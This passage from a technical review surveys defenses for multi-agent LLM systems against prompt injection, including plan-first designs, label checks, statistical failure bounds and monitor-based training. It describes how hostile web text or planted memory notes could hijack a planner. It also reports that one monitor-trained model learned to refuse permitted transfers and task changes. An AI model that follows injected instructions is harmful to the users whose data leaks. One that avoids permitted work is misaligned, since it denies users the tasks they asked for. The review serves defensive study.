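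The menu and the limit make the system less flexible. P can't add a "payment analyst" role during the run, and a planner that needs 32 video readers can use only as many as the limit allows. The check also fails if the menu exists only in the prompt, because the 84 chains then don't describe what the subagents can do. The model contains labels instead of text, so it can't show that R opened the right customer's file.

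### A plan made before reading

Even when the menu of permitted calls is fixed, a web page can influence which one P makes next. CaMeL prevents this within a single request by writing the program first. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) extends the idea to agents that keep results for later requests.

SPA calls its planner once per request, before any tool runs. The planner writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, process text with a model that has no tools, show something to the user, branch, and loop. A program then checks the plan by tracing secrecy and trust labels through it. If the plan passes, an interpreter runs it exactly as written. If it fails, the request ends. The planner gets no explanation or second attempt, because it could otherwise keep revising an unsafe plan until a version passed.

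The check also covers the leak through the choice of delegate. In SPA's language, a plan that chooses a web reader based on R's extract has to use a branch. Every step in either branch then takes the extract's label, so the check rejects the plan before any call happens. A variable set inside a branch also disappears when the branch ends, which rules out the leak that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL, where a skipped assignment reveals information.

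Stored results need separate treatment. Suppose Ana asks for news about Tarn Bakery on Monday, and on Tuesday asks P to use "yesterday's news" in a report. SPA stores Monday's digest with its label. Tuesday's planner receives Monday's request, the format of the stored result and a description that Monday's planner wrote before reading any pages, but not the digest itself. It can only include a step that retrieves the digest, which is still labeled U (untrusted). A hostile sentence in the digest therefore can't affect Tuesday's plan.

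Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a version they built by splitting its 97 tasks into successive requests.

| Version of SPA | Tasks done, one request | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks done, several requests | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan first, no label check | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Plan first, with label check | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| No label check, and later planners see stored text | – | – | 65.9% | 0.6% |

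Planning first was enough to stop nearly all of these attacks. In the single-request test, the label check prevented only the remaining four successes in 949 attacked runs, and it cut the share of completed tasks almost in half. The test provides little evidence about delayed attacks. In the last row, exposing stored text to later planners barely raised the attack rate, although it should be dangerous, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that these attacks test that route only weakly.

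The label check would also reject Ana's report if the mail tool requires trusted input, because SPA sets one trust requirement for all of a tool's inputs and the body of her report contains W's digest. If the tool accepts untrusted input, W's text may supply the address. Separate requirements for each argument would solve this, and Girrens and Wang suggest them as future work. Data-dependent tasks also remain difficult, as they do for CaMeL.

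A plan can satisfy every label and still fail because a subagent lacks the information it needs. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, look for this kind of fault. They represent a workflow in Lean as a graph and check it in three layers:

1. Every step must be reachable, and every variable it reads must already have a value.
2. Every step has conditions that must hold before it and conditions it should establish. Lean checks that earlier steps establish whatever a later step needs.
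3. After a run, Lean, ordinary programs and a language model check whether each step did what it should, in order to locate the one that failed.

The second layer depends on an assumption, called *LLMExec*, that the model can carry out a step successfully if the step's starting conditions hold. Moon and Varshney instead assume that the model may return anything. Under *LLMExec*, Lean4Agent proves that a plan fits together if every component works correctly. It does not protect against a hijacked W, and its experiments measured task success rather than security.

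In one faulty workflow, each step started with an empty context, even though the step that verified a software fix needed evidence from earlier steps. P would make the same mistake by asking M to send "the report above" when M can't see the conversation.

Wang and colleagues compared three workflows that passed the second layer with three that failed, on each of two benchmarks and with five models. On 50 hard programming problems, the passing workflows solved 58.3% and the failing ones 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. Each benchmark had only six workflows, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

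A language model wrote the conditions, and 36 of 1,460 (2.5%) were wrong, mostly because they were too permissive. Correcting them changed none of the verdicts. This is encouraging if the goal is to find mistakes, but an attacker could exploit a single permissive condition in a security policy.

### Counting failures

Sensible context sharing has no formal definition, so testers have to define failure for a particular kind of task and count how often P fails. Suppose they record no failures in 1,000 independent delegations. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of that result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.003, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 0.3% per delegation. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in ten independent delegations is 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 3%.

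Large swarms require much more testing. To bound the risk per task at 1%, testers need about 2,980 clean delegations if each task has ten delegations, and about 89,400 if each has 300. Testing complete tasks is better because the calculation no longer assumes that delegations within a task fail independently. A record of 299 clean tasks also bounds the risk per task at 1%, and with 300 delegations per task, it takes about as much work as testing delegations individually.

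A test also has to give the delegator a chance to fail. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) describes a suitable setting, in which a planner holds a restricted document and has at most six actions to get specialist help. In one condition, the planner can choose between a compliant specialist from its own organisation and a more attractive one outside. In another, it can first transform the document in ways that make the local permissions look more generous, although the original restriction still applies. The equivalent in Ana's system would be a summary of the payment history that has lost its S mark.

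Statistical certification of language models uses the same kind of calculation. *Lumos* (2025) describes a certifier that draws prompts independently from a stated distribution, counts the acceptable responses and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval. This interval generalises the calculation above to records with some failures. The result might be that a response to a prompt from that distribution is safe with probability at least 0.99.

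The 0.3% bound holds only for pages drawn at random, and an attacker chooses his pages. Suppose one web page in 10,000 contains wording that makes P leak. A test of 1,000 random pages will miss that wording about 90% of the time and produce the 0.3% bound. An attacker who discovers the wording can put it on every page he controls, and P will leak every time it reads one.

A change in the mix of tasks can have the same effect without an attacker. Suppose disputed accounts make up 0.1% of the test tasks and P mishandles half of them. A test of 1,000 tasks will then show no failures about 61% of the time. If a new department raises the share of disputed accounts to 20%, P will fail in 10% of tasks.

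*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses measured failure rates. This suits a program that removes names from R's extract but sometimes misses one. In the paper's example, a classifier gives one message a 45% chance of containing protected information and another a 25% chance. A monitor that ignores everything below 50% allows an outgoing call that depends on both, although the chance that at least one is sensitive is 59% if the two are independent and could be as high as 70% if they are not. The paper's method computes upper bounds that hold whatever the correlations, but it assumes that attackers can't influence how often the tools fail. That assumption would need further evidence for a name remover that reads text from W.

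Correlation matters more when an attack needs several successes in a row. Suppose W passes on a hidden instruction 1% of the time and P follows it 1% of the time. The attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts if the two failures are independent, but may succeed once in 100 if one weakness in shared weights causes both.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies what can be inferred about repeated attempts at such multi-step tasks from a record of no successes. It reanalyses a 2024 evaluation in which a model failed all ten tries at each of four steps. The target is 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing all four steps is at most 1%. The record meets this target for up to 185 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. An agent with a lasting memory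 may be closer to the second case, because a planted note can survive until the next request.

Both figures assume that the success rates measured from prepared starting points also limit the rates in real use, whatever the prior history. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and point out that the test doesn't check it. The assumption fails for P if long conversations make P more careless than the short ones in the test do.

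According to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), the structure of the contracts between components survives a model update, but developers have to estimate the probabilities again from new runs.

### Training on the monitor's decisions

A runtime monitor prevents forbidden actions but can't always save the task. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a simulated delivery experiment in which no guarded run broke a rule (the upper confidence limit on the violation rate was 1.0%) and 85.0% ended in a delivery. The monitor refused at least one action in 308 runs. The agent found a permitted alternative in 80.5% of these and gave up in the other 60, where none existed. Better training could therefore have avoided some refusals but not saved any deliveries. The stronger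 reason to train the model is that it will then attempt fewer forbidden actions that the monitor could miss.

The best evidence that this works comes from single agents. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) had the open model Qwen3-8B attempt AgentDojo tasks and replayed its runs through a monitor. Yu then trained the model to favour successful runs that broke no rule over runs with a violation, which were cut off just after the forbidden call. For comparison, Yu trained other copies to avoid different sets of bad runs. The table shows results on new tasks under attack, with the monitor switched off.

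| Runs the model learned to avoid | Runs with a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Failures without a violation | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Runs in which an attack succeeded | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| Runs that the monitor rejected | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

The model learned more about the rules from the monitor's decisions than from successful attacks. Because the monitor also defined what counted as a violation, the model might have learned only what the monitor measures. That is less likely because successful attacks, which the benchmark judged separately, also fell. Training only on banking and travel tasks also reduced violations on a set of office tasks from 34.8% to 16.7%. When the monitor was switched back on, it intervened in 8.8% of runs instead of 39.2%.

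Part of the improvement came from the model avoiding guarded tools. After training, permitted money transfers fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs, and the model completed none of the travel tasks that required it to change something, down from 64.3%. A planner trained this way might learn never to call R.

The model can also learn the monitor's mistakes. In 26 of the 71 successful training runs that counted as violations, the monitor had flagged the action the user requested. Yu recommends replaying the untrained model's runs first to find such errors.

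Yu's monitor judged the training runs after they had finished, but a monitor can also block actions during training. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents were trained to cross a grid without slipping into lava. Those trained with this kind of monitor had few accidents, while an agent trained without one reached a reasonable score but kept having accidents throughout training. None of these agents were language models.

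Training an agent with a monitor doesn't necessarily make it safe without one. In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reused a monitor's signal as a training reward for language-model agents that repair overloaded power grids. With the monitor removed, the agent trained on the full signal scored 0.844, compared with 0.778 for the untrained agent. None of the agents trained on simpler rewards beat the untrained agent. A company should therefore keep the monitor after training.

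No published experiment seems to have compared how often orchestrators trained with and without a monitor make forbidden delegations. The closest evidence is a case study in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), where a main agent asks a subagent to analyse two satellite images. The untrained agent gives the subagent a whole directory and three tools, while the trained agent gives it only the two image files, one metadata file and one reading tool, and still completes the task. One case can't show how often training has this effect.

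Other work supplies parts of such an experiment. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) uses a reward that penalises excess privilege and gives credit for correct requests for more authority. The orchestrator rewards described earlier have neither term. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) defines a delegator that learns which subagent to use and how much authority to transfer, within a set of safe decisions that someone else has to write. A useful test would also count legitimate delegations, because an orchestrator that stops delegating commits no violations.

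### Choosing a check and knowing when to repeat it

If an attacker can choose the inputs and a single failure would be serious, a measured failure rate is not enough, and the company needs a proof that covers every output of the model. Measurement is reasonable for mistakes that are easy to correct and that nobody is trying to cause. Human approval is necessary when the right answer depends on what Ana or the company wants.

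| Question about Ana's system | What the answer should rest on | Repeat for new weights? | For a new tool? | For a new role? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can W read records, or can mail go to an address Ana didn't name? | proof | no | yes | yes |
| Can a request to W, or the choice of web reader, depend on the records? | proof | only if training used confidential data | yes | yes |
| Does the monitor see every effect? | inspection and tests with scripted attackers | no, if the surrounding software is unchanged | yes | yes |
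| Does P give each subagent the context it needs? | measurement on complete tasks | yes | yes | yes |
| How much legitimate work does the monitor block? | measurement | yes | yes | yes |
| How often does the name remover miss a name? | measurement, on text no attacker controls | if the name remover is a model | if it brings new kinds of text | if it brings new kinds of text |
| May this extract leave the company? May this new address receive the report? | human approval | each time | each time | each time |

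"New weights" means new weights in any role, not only P's. As in APPA, each approval should cover one exact action. Tomašev and colleagues recommend treating high-stakes permissions differently from low-stakes ones and writing the rules as versioned code, which lets a company verify them before deployment. A revised policy needs its own check, even if no model, tool or role has changed.

The task mix can change without anyone editing the system. If the company records the task type of each request, it can compare the current mix with the one it tested. When requests about disputed accounts rise from 0.1% of the total to 20%, it should repeat the measurements.
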